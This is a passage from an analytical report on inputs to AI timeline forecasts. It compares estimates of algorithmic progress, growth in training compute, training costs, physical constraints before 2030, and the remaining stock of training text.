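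*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When the study limits the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and subtracts the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining algorithmic gain is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this closely matches Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The match offers limited reassurance because Epoch AI's figure is about training rather than running models, Amodei's is an informal guess, and the price study drew part of its data from Epoch AI.

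### Experiments that would separate the causes

Gundlach and colleagues varied algorithms and scale but not data, while Patel and Han varied algorithms and data at a small scale. The obvious next experiment would vary all three. Researchers could train models with the standard recipe from each of five years on the standard dataset from each of those years, and repeat every combination with several amounts of compute, up to 1e22 FLOP. Comparing recipes on the same dataset would show how much better algorithms help, and comparing datasets under the same recipe would show the same for data. If either gain grew with compute, it would depend on scale.

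This wouldn't be very expensive. At 4e17 FLOP per dollar, the 2025 price in Cotra's projection, a run of 1e22 FLOP costs $25,000, so the 25 combinations would cost about $600,000 at the largest budget. The smaller runs would add little. Researchers would also have to find good settings for every combination, which could raise the cost several-fold, but the total would still be well below the $13.3 million that Thompson's lab received. According to Ho, Gundlach's experiments were so small mainly because computation was in short supply.

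Researchers could isolate catch-up progress by running the newest recipe on two datasets, one of which contains only text from before language models were common. The difference in results would show how much a new model gains from the outputs of older ones, provided the two datasets are otherwise similar. To measure progress in post-training, researchers would need developers to disclose how much computation they spend on it and to apply post-training methods from several different years to the same base model.

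To test Cotra's original reason for slowing the rate, someone would have to write a set of difficult tasks, keep them secret, and give them to models from several years whose training computation is known. If the computation needed for a given score fell much more slowly than on public benchmarks, that would directly support Cotra's discount. Hernandez and Brown's similar halving times for AlexNet and ResNet-50 don't settle this, because researchers were working hard to improve on both. The text that OpenAI keeps out of training is closer to what such a test needs. But predicting text is still far from transformative work, and an outsider would need to know each model's training computation to calculate a rate.

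### Whether the range narrowed

Each estimate in the table is the factor by which the computation needed falls in a year. The ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise. The width is the number of orders of magnitude between the ends of the range.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Assumption for a transformative model | 1.3 | 1.26 to 1.41, depending on the anchor | 0.05 |
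| Hernandez and Brown | Reaching AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | None given | |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 | 0.9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, as published | Pretraining | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 0.6 |
| The same study, with updated data | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 1.6 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 | 1.3 |
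| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 | 1 to 50, across three model families | 1.7 |
| MIRI | Catch-up | 16 or 57; overall view 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, from experiments | 2.1 | None given | |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running finished models | 3 | None given | |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | None given | |
| Epoch AI's review | Ho's guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1.4 |

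The central estimate of algorithmic progress has clearly risen. Improvement by a factor of 3 a year adds 0.48 orders of magnitude of effective compute annually, about four times as much as Cotra's factor of 1.3, which brings forecast dates closer. Even the factor of 2.1 from Gundlach and colleagues adds almost three times as much as Cotra's. Her figure holds only for very small training runs, which nobody expects to produce transformative AI.

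The central estimates published up to 2024 run from 1.7 to 2.7, a spread of 0.2 orders of magnitude, while the later ones run from 1.6 to 57, a spread of about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Much of this increase comes from adding catch-up progress and post-training, so on its own it isn't a fair test of whether the uncertainty fell. The central estimates for language model pretraining, a fairer test, lie between 2.1 and 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also concludes that estimates from training and from running models agree once they leave out hardware and pricing.

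But the true value could still lie in a wide range, even though the central estimates agree. Several of these studies use Epoch AI's data and similar assumptions, so they could share an error, as the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity could have. The intervals within the studies have also widened. The clearest case is the 2024 language-model study, whose interval grew from 0.6 orders of magnitude to 1.6 even though the question stayed the same and the data improved. The two 80% intervals in the table also understate the change. If those distributions are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the matching 95% intervals would be about two orders of magnitude wide for Ho and three for Scher.

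Most of the widening in the range corrects for overconfidence in Cotra's fixed halving times. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times per year reflects the uncertainty better, but it implies that better algorithms would contribute anywhere from 3 to 17 orders of magnitude over a decade. A forecaster interested in the first transformative model can set aside the catch-up estimates and use the central values of 2.1 to 6 from the studies of pretraining and leading models. Those values still imply 3 to 8 orders of magnitude over ten years, compared with about one at Cotra's rate.

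## How fast training computation grows

Training computation is easier to measure than algorithmic progress, because anyone who knows how a model was built can count the operations. OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* provided the first widely used estimate of its growth: the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. Cotra cited this trend in support of her assumption that somebody would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

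OpenAI estimated the computation in a training run in two ways. The first method multiplies the operations a network performs on one example by the number of examples, and by three, because training also passes backwards through the network. The second multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and the length of the run, and assumes the chips achieve about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five or six days, the two methods give 4.7e17 and 5.0e17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

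The estimates were good, but the trend didn't last. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, took about 2e23 FLOP to train. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have reached about 7e28 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of that. Within months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) had argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that developers would soon be unable to afford such growth. OpenAI had also warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon.

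### Why the 2018 trend was too steep

OpenAI had fitted its trend to 15 systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than a thousand citations. They used OpenAI's two methods to estimate training computation when developers hadn't published a figure, and counted only the final training run because papers rarely report earlier trial runs. To allow for errors, they refitted the trend a thousand times, each time multiplying the estimates by random numbers between a half and two.

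| Period and models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all models | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary models | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, unusually large models | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Sevilla and colleagues confirmed OpenAI's finding of fast growth from AlexNet to the end of 2017, with a doubling time of 3.7 months and an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. They thought the slower growth afterwards could mean either that a single trend had slowed down, or that companies had started a separate class of very expensive projects in late 2015 and OpenAI had drawn one line through both classes. In the second case, OpenAI's line would be too steep because it started with ordinary models and ended with AlphaGo Zero, which cost an estimated $35 million. They preferred this explanation, although they had picked out the large models by eye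 before choosing a statistical threshold that matched.

It was also possible to underestimate how fast computation was growing. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled. His evidence was that GPT-3, in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, which implied a doubling time of more than two years.

Sevilla and colleagues' growth rate for large models soon proved too low. They estimated a doubling time of 9.9 months, or 2.3-fold growth a year. At that rate, the training computation of the largest language model would have grown from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP to about 3e24 by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Even the fast end of their interval gives only a third of GPT-4's computation. They had warned that their data included few large models and that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

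Two years later, with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* used a new definition, counting a model as frontier if its training computation was among the ten largest at its release. The computation used to train these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The 4.2-fold figure excludes two AlphaGo programs, which used most of their computation to simulate games. Including them lowers it to 3.3-fold.

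| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs, 2012 to 2018 | 11.5-fold | None given |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | Largest runs, 2018 to 2020 | Less than 1.4-fold | None given |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large models, 2015 to 2022 | 2.3-fold | 1.6 to 2.9 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, after 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 4 to 6 (90%) |

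Epoch AI checked its recommended growth rate of four- to fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection for March 2023 is 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP, which includes GPT-4's 2e25. This is a weak test, because GPT-4 was in the data that produced the rate. When Epoch AI used only models released before GPT-3, it got growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier ones. Those rates project 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP for GPT-4, a range of almost one order of magnitude after less than three years. This range also includes GPT-4's figure, which OpenAI's trend missed by three orders of magnitude.

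Researchers narrowed the range for growth in training computation more than for any other input. In 2021, extrapolating the published trends for a decade gave anywhere from about 1.5 to more than 10 orders of magnitude of growth. Epoch AI's current interval of four- to sixfold growth per year gives 6.0 to 7.8. The comparable range for algorithmic progress is still 3 to 17 orders of magnitude.

It is less clear that Cotra's report had much to do with it. Sevilla and colleagues say they hoped their paper would improve forecasts of AI progress, a much broader aim than supplying a value for her model. But Open Philanthropy was already funding Sevilla when he wrote the paper, which is a closer link than its later grants to Epoch AI suggest.

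### What a training run costs

Cotra's model projected the price of computation and the willingness to spend separately, so both need checking.

Her assumption about the price of computation has held up well. She assumed that it halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys about 32% more computation each year, close to Epoch AI's long-run figure of about 30%. For the period since 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives 49% a year, but the improvement was very uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A rate measured over three years therefore depends heavily on when a new generation of chips arrives.

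Her estimate of the price of computation was further off. In 2020 she assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025, and in 2022 she raised this to 3.8e18. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she had based the first figure on an older chip, on rental prices that large companies don't pay, and on chips running at a third of their top speed when developers were reaching about half. Correcting these three assumptions about current conditions raised her estimate almost tenfold, equivalent to about eight years of progress at the rate of price decline she assumed.

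Spending grew much faster than prices fell. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) added up the costs of hardware, energy and staff, and compared the total with the price of renting the same computation from a cloud provider. They found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures, since if computation grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys 43% more computation each year.

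Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about right, even though the trend she cited for it was far too steep. xAI spent around $500 million training Grok 4 that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). She had expected spending to rise sooner. In 2020 she thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of that year, counting runs that companies keep secret, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million by one estimate. In 2022, after technology stocks had fallen, she became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025.

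### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament shows how well other people predicted these inputs. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Three questions were close to Cotra's inputs: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training an image classifier to AlexNet's standard. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and five or six AI specialists answered each of these. Because there were so few AI specialists, the organisers grouped them with experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

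| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023; about $500 million in 2025 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
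| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 months for image classifiers |

The organisers derived the superforecasters' rates for price and spending from their answers for 2024 and 2050. The rates can't be scored until 2050, but the 2024 answers could be checked at the end of that year, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found two of them already wrong by 2023. The largest run had already cost more than $35 million. Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and Cotra's figure was certain to be closer than theirs.

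The price result depends on which price one counts, though. The superforecasters had to forecast the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP to train, so at a cost of $500 million its developer got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar. That is closer to the superforecasters' number than to Cotra's, but the $500 million may include more than chips.

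The spending forecast was clearly too low. If $35 million doubles every 8.4 years from 2024, the largest training run in 2050 will cost about $300 million. Grok 4 cost more than that in 2025. Many forecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. One argument in their discussions was that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Others had started from out-of-date prices. Cotra instead started from what a company could afford if it expected to build a transformative model, and worked backwards.

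With the superforecasters' median answers as inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that developers can afford transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% with her own inputs, and the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive answers give 32% by 2050 and their most conservative give 7%. Spending growth was the largest cause of the difference, and it is also the input the superforecasters have forecast worst so far. Their forecasts for algorithms were much closer to the later evidence than Cotra's, although their question was about image classifiers and hers was about transformative AI.

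### What could slow growth before 2030

A good measurement of past growth doesn't show how long that growth can continue. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI said it was already investigating whether shortages of data, money, power or chips would slow the trend. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published later that year, estimates the largest training run that each physical constraint would permit by 2030.

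The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4e25 FLOP. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, for a total of 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would use about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

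To see whether a developer could get that much power, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts spread over several sites. Nearly every step is uncertain, and the final range is 2 to 45 gigawatts.

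The table adds the average yearly growth that would take developers from Grok 4, in mid-2025, to each limit by the end of 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 | Growth per year from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP | 1.7- to 3.2-fold |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | 2.0- to 4.5-fold |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | 2.6- to 5.3-fold |
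| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | 2.4- to 10-fold |
| Delays within the computation | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | 4.9- to 9.2-fold |

The last constraint arises because a network has to process its layers in order. Developers can train on more examples at once, but beyond some number the extra examples add little, so a large enough run would take too long no matter how many chips developers used.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. The increase in scale from GPT-4 to such a run would be as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. Training computation would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030, a noticeably slower rate than the recent fivefold. If it kept growing fivefold a year, developers would need more power than the top of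 the estimated range.

Longer runs can't help indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth to them, but considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, partly because a developer would miss out on better methods in the meantime. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth of 4.8-fold a year would fall to about 2.8-fold. (Epoch AI also says that runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year. That is closer to a fifth of the growth, and would leave 3.4-fold.)

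The study didn't consider whether companies would want to spend the money, which may matter more than any of the limits it examined. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total roughly tripled, which it could do by taking a larger share. If the two companies kept up that pace, they would use about 80% of the total within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry. Continued fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

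Forecasts of how fast training computation will grow differ much more than measurements of how fast it has grown, so more precise measurements won't settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that exponential growth will continue to 2030 unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly or supplies run short. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that growth will become three to four times slower, starting between 2027 and 2029. Dividing the logarithm of fivefold annual growth by three to four gives 1.5- to 1.7-fold growth a year. Over a decade, 1.5-fold annual growth would increase training computation by less than two orders of magnitude, compared with seven at fivefold.

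### Tracking data centres and chips

Epoch AI now collects data on the supplies that it had to project in its 2024 study. In 2025 it began tracking large data centres with satellite images and building permits, and in 2026 it added figures on chip sales. It also has a dataset on the main chip designers' use of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which the study identified as the bottlenecks in making AI chips.

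The close match suggests that the study shaped the data collection, but Epoch AI doesn't say so. It says it tracks construction because this gives early signs of how fast capacity is growing "and where it may run into limits". It also mentions that infrastructure had become a major focus of investment and public attention in 2025, which could have been reason enough. The link between the study and Epoch AI's later work on electricity is better documented. *Power demands of frontier AI training*, also from Epoch AI, cites the 2030 study's analysis of power limits.

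The new data have already changed estimates of how fast the supply of computing power is growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Both rates are below the fivefold annual growth in the computation used for training runs. Developers can run chips for longer and give one run a larger share of them, but they can't keep increasing either for long.

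### GPT-5 and the missing figures

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

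The explanation is that around September 2024, researchers found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training far more valuable. Before then, most developers had used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. In a rough example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could match that performance while spending only $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and OpenAI did not have time for the extra experiments and data this would have taken.

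Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In 2024, most of this capacity went to experiments rather than to final training runs or running models for customers. A forecaster who tracked only the computation used in the final training run would have seen a decline in 2025, even though spending nearly doubled.

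The best models were also no longer necessarily the ones trained with the most computation. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its computation, while growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied it by 56. The largest runs kept growing, but some, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, produced models that weren't clearly better than smaller rivals. The trend still accurately describes the largest runs, but it has become a worse guide to how much computation the best systems need, which is what a timeline model uses it to estimate.

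Training computation is also harder to define because distillation and reasoning, which already complicate estimates of algorithmic progress, both rely on computation outside the final training run. Timeline models that compare the computation used in one training run with one requirement have no obvious way to include it.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of total training computation. Further growth would then require larger runs again. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch AI's data summary from that month still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

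Developers have largely stopped publishing the details that made the early measurements possible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies no longer report their models' parameter counts, so OpenAI's first method, counting operations, rarely works for those models. You notes that Epoch AI has limited data on the training runs of closed models after early 2025, so estimates for 2026 models are scarce.

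The second method still gives an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used all of them for one 100-day training run at a third of their top speed, the run would have reached about 5e27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4's training run. But OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and its customers, and outsiders can't tell how many were left for training.

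## How much training data exists

A larger training run needs more data as well as more chips. Cotra told Filan that her model leaves out possible shortages of data and of training environments (settings, such as games, in which an AI system practises a task). A sensitivity analysis of her model couldn't have ranked these shortages, because it only varies the inputs already in the model. Epoch AI's guide to her report mentions that computation, unlike data, has a standard unit, which is one attraction of building a model on it.

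Her formula implies that a transformative model with 3e14 parameters and K at 1,700 needs about 6.5e14 training examples. At her shortest horizon, each example is one subjective second, or three to four words, so the total is about 2e15 words, or 3 quadrillion tokens at 0.8 words per token. Epoch AI later estimated the usable stock of public text at about a tenth of that. Her model estimated the compute needed to process the examples but did not account for where they would come from.

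Anyone who uses a sensitivity analysis to set a research agenda therefore needs a second list, of everything that must be true for the model's output to be the date they care about, and can then estimate how likely each item is to fail. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) did something like this in *Will we run out of ML data?* by polling colleagues at Epoch AI. The average answer was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040. If every such slowdown pushed transformative AI past 2050, Cotra's 47% probability that it arrives by then would fall to about 38%. This probably overstates the effect, and her 10% weight on "none of these" may already cover part of it. But a drop of nine percentage points is as large as the effect of some of the changes she tried in her spreadsheet.

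Villalobos and colleagues cite the 2022 blog post *Chinchilla's wild implications* rather than her remark, so her remark doesn't seem to have prompted the research. In the post, nostalgebraist applied the Chinchilla scaling law to an estimate of the available high-quality text and concluded that there was only enough to train a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Epoch AI already had records of the sizes of past training datasets, so it could estimate when the text would run out.

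### The 2022 estimate

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, separately estimated the amount of high-quality text and of text of any kind. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed some filter, such as peer review for a paper or upvotes for a web page. For scientific papers, they took an estimate of 114 million English articles online in 2014, added 50% for growth since then, and multiplied by 6,000 words per article to get about 1 trillion words. They made similar estimates for digitised books and public code. Since these three sources made up 30 to 50% of a typical high-quality dataset, they scaled the sum up to 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

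The researchers used five methods to estimate how much text of any kind exists. Their central estimates ranged from 96 trillion words, based on a public archive of web pages, to 146 quadrillion, based on all the speech that digital devices handle. The combined 90% interval covered three orders of magnitude. They thought a single rich company could probably get about 100 trillion words. Reaching 10 quadrillion might take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, calls and meetings for years.

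They projected demand in two ways. The first extended the historical trend, in which the largest text datasets doubled every 16 months. The second started from projections of training computation. Under the Chinchilla law, the best dataset size grows with the square root of computation, so 100 times as much computation requires 10 times as much text. Under both methods, developers would run out of high-quality text in 2024, and the 90% intervals together span early 2023 to late 2025. Text of any kind would last until 2032 under the first method and 2040 under the second.

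### The 2024 estimate

Two years later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion. Its median estimate for when developers would have used all of it was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google finds it on 250 million pages, the index holds about 250 billion pages. That was their median estimate, and it corresponds to about 510 trillion tokens. The sample may contain too much English, but correcting for this would raise the total by a factor of 2.25 at most. The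 index also hasn't clearly grown over the past decade. Since 2 to 16% of web links break every year, old pages may be disappearing about as fast as people write new ones.

If developers balance model size and data most efficiently, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times the computation used for Grok 4 in mid-2025. If the computation used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale in about 2028, as Villalobos and colleagues expected. Power supplies may allow only threefold growth, in which case developers would reach it in late 2029.

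But developers often use more text than this balance calls for. A smaller model trained on more data costs less to run, which matters to a company with millions of users. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on ten times as many tokens as the Chinchilla law recommends for its size. If everyone used five times the recommended amount, the text would run out in 2027. At a hundred times the recommended amount, it would have run out in 2025.

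### What a larger stock buys

The date depends on the stock S, the largest dataset in use D, and the factor g by which datasets grow each year:

years to exhaustion = ln(S / D) / ln(g)

Under the Chinchilla law, the recommended amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter, so ten times that amount for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 is about 14 trillion tokens. The table projects forward from that figure in spring 2024, when Meta released the model, first at the 2.4-fold yearly growth in the 2024 study and then at the 1.7-fold yearly growth in the 2022 study.

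| Stock of usable text | Exhausted at 2.4-fold growth | Exhausted at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | mid-2026 | early 2028 |
| 300 trillion | late 2027 | early 2030 |
| 600 trillion | mid-2028 | mid-2031 |
| 1 quadrillion | early 2029 | mid-2032 |

If datasets grow at the faster rate, doubling the stock of text from 300 to 600 trillion tokens delays exhaustion by less than ten months, and the 90% interval for the stock, which spans a factor of ten, moves the date by only 2.6 years. Slower dataset growth delays the central estimate by more than two years with no change in the stock. A better forecast of demand was therefore more useful for predicting the date than a better count of the world's text.

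Private text would make equally little difference. Facebook holds perhaps 100 trillion tokens, and people send about 165 trillion a year through Meta's messaging apps. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding all private text could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens and delay running out of data by a year and a half. They doubt that developers would use it on that scale, because that would seriously violate people's privacy and because the text is split among competing companies.

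Using data more efficiently could matter more, because it slows the yearly growth in the number of tokens developers need. By one estimate, algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and some unknown part of this comes from learning more from each token. If that part is half, one token becomes as useful as 1.6 tokens were a year earlier, and developers who want 2.4-fold yearly growth in useful data need only 1.5 times as many tokens each year. With 300 trillion tokens, they would run out in late 2031 instead of late 2027.

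Running out of text also wouldn't stop progress immediately, because developers could keep making models larger while reusing the same text. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that developers who run out can't scale up their models efficiently any more. Under the Chinchilla law, when model size and data are in balance, a little over half of the reducible error comes from the limited data, and even an infinitely large model would leave that part. A balanced run could match the infinitely large model's error with 8.6 times as much data and 5.9 times as many parameters, or roughly 50 times the computation. Enlarging the model alone therefore can't improve it more than an increase of about 50-fold in balanced training would. Epoch AI's refitted values for the law give nearly the same limit, and Villalobos and colleagues give a similar one of about two orders of magnitude.

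### Whether the range narrowed

The table converts the 2022 figures from words to tokens. Ranges for the stock are in brackets.

| | 2022 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| All text on indexed web pages | 280 trillion (65 trillion to 8 quadrillion) | 510 trillion (130 trillion to 2.1 quadrillion) |
| Usable text | 11 trillion (6 to 21 trillion) | 300 trillion (100 trillion to 1 quadrillion) |
| Median year of exhaustion | 2024 | 2028 |
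| Range for that year | early 2023 to late 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

The range for the amount of text on the web narrowed from about 2.1 orders of magnitude to 1.2, and its central estimate less than doubled. But the range for usable text, which determines when the data is projected to run out, grew from 0.6 orders of magnitude to 1.0 and moved up so far that the old and new intervals don't overlap. The range of projected dates more than doubled in width, even though the later range is only an 80% interval. The first study was clearly overconfident. Llama 3 was trained on 14 trillion tokens, more than that study's central estimate of all the high-quality text in the world.

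Most of the change came from two findings about how models learn. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that about half of a good dataset must be books, papers and similar material, which are scarce. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than collections of such material, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised it another two- to fivefold. The 2022 interval accounted for errors in counting books and papers, but not for the possibility that developers might need far fewer of them.

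Other media contributed little to the revision. If an image is worth about 30 tokens of text, the world's photographs from the past decade come to a few hundred trillion tokens, and online video to about a quadrillion. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, adding a quadrillion tokens to the stock of usable text would delay its exhaustion by about 20 months. Video is much easier to produce than text, though. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all the camera sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce a thousand times as much video as the web now holds, though most of it would presumably contain little of interest.

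### Generated data and training environments

AI systems can also write their own training data. In 2024 Sam Altman said that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. At that rate they would produce about 46 trillion tokens a year and match the usable stock of human text in six or seven years. But a model trained on its own unchecked output learns its mistakes, and can lose the rarer parts of what it had learned. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought generated data reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. In those fields a computer can often check the results and discard the failures.

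Reinforcement learning in constructed environments relies on the same kind of checking. A developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and an automatic test of success. The model tries many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If it makes a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, one task yields 10 million tokens, and 30 million tasks would yield as many as the whole usable stock of text. These tokens are less useful than human ones, because a long attempt may produce only a single pass or fail. But the developer is now limited by the supply of good tasks, reliable tests and computation to run the attempts, rather than by what people have written.

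According to Epoch AI, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. None of Epoch AI's ten most-read short pieces that year was about the stock of text, but this is weak evidence of where research was heading, since the list only reflects what visitors to its website clicked on. Besiroglu's departure from Epoch AI to co-lead Mechanize, a startup that builds virtual work environments and training data, may be better evidence.

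According to a commentary by Data Stewards, Stanford's AI Index reports that leading researchers are increasingly concerned about "peak data", the point at which developers have effectively used up high-quality human text. The commentary repeats a projection of 2026 to 2032, the same range as in the 2024 study, and treats peak data as a possible ceiling on AI progress. Such a ceiling is much less plausible than it was in 2022, because the growth of reinforcement learning has given developers something other than human text to scale up.

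### Volume and coverage

A more basic objection is that counting tokens measures the wrong thing. A model won't learn to run a clinical trial from a trillion tokens of forum arguments. Text on the web also mostly records finished work, such as a published paper or the final version of a program, and leaves out the failed attempts that came before. If a skill is missing from the data, adding more of the same data may not help. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't explored this, and suggested identifying valuable skills and then checking which datasets could help models learn them.

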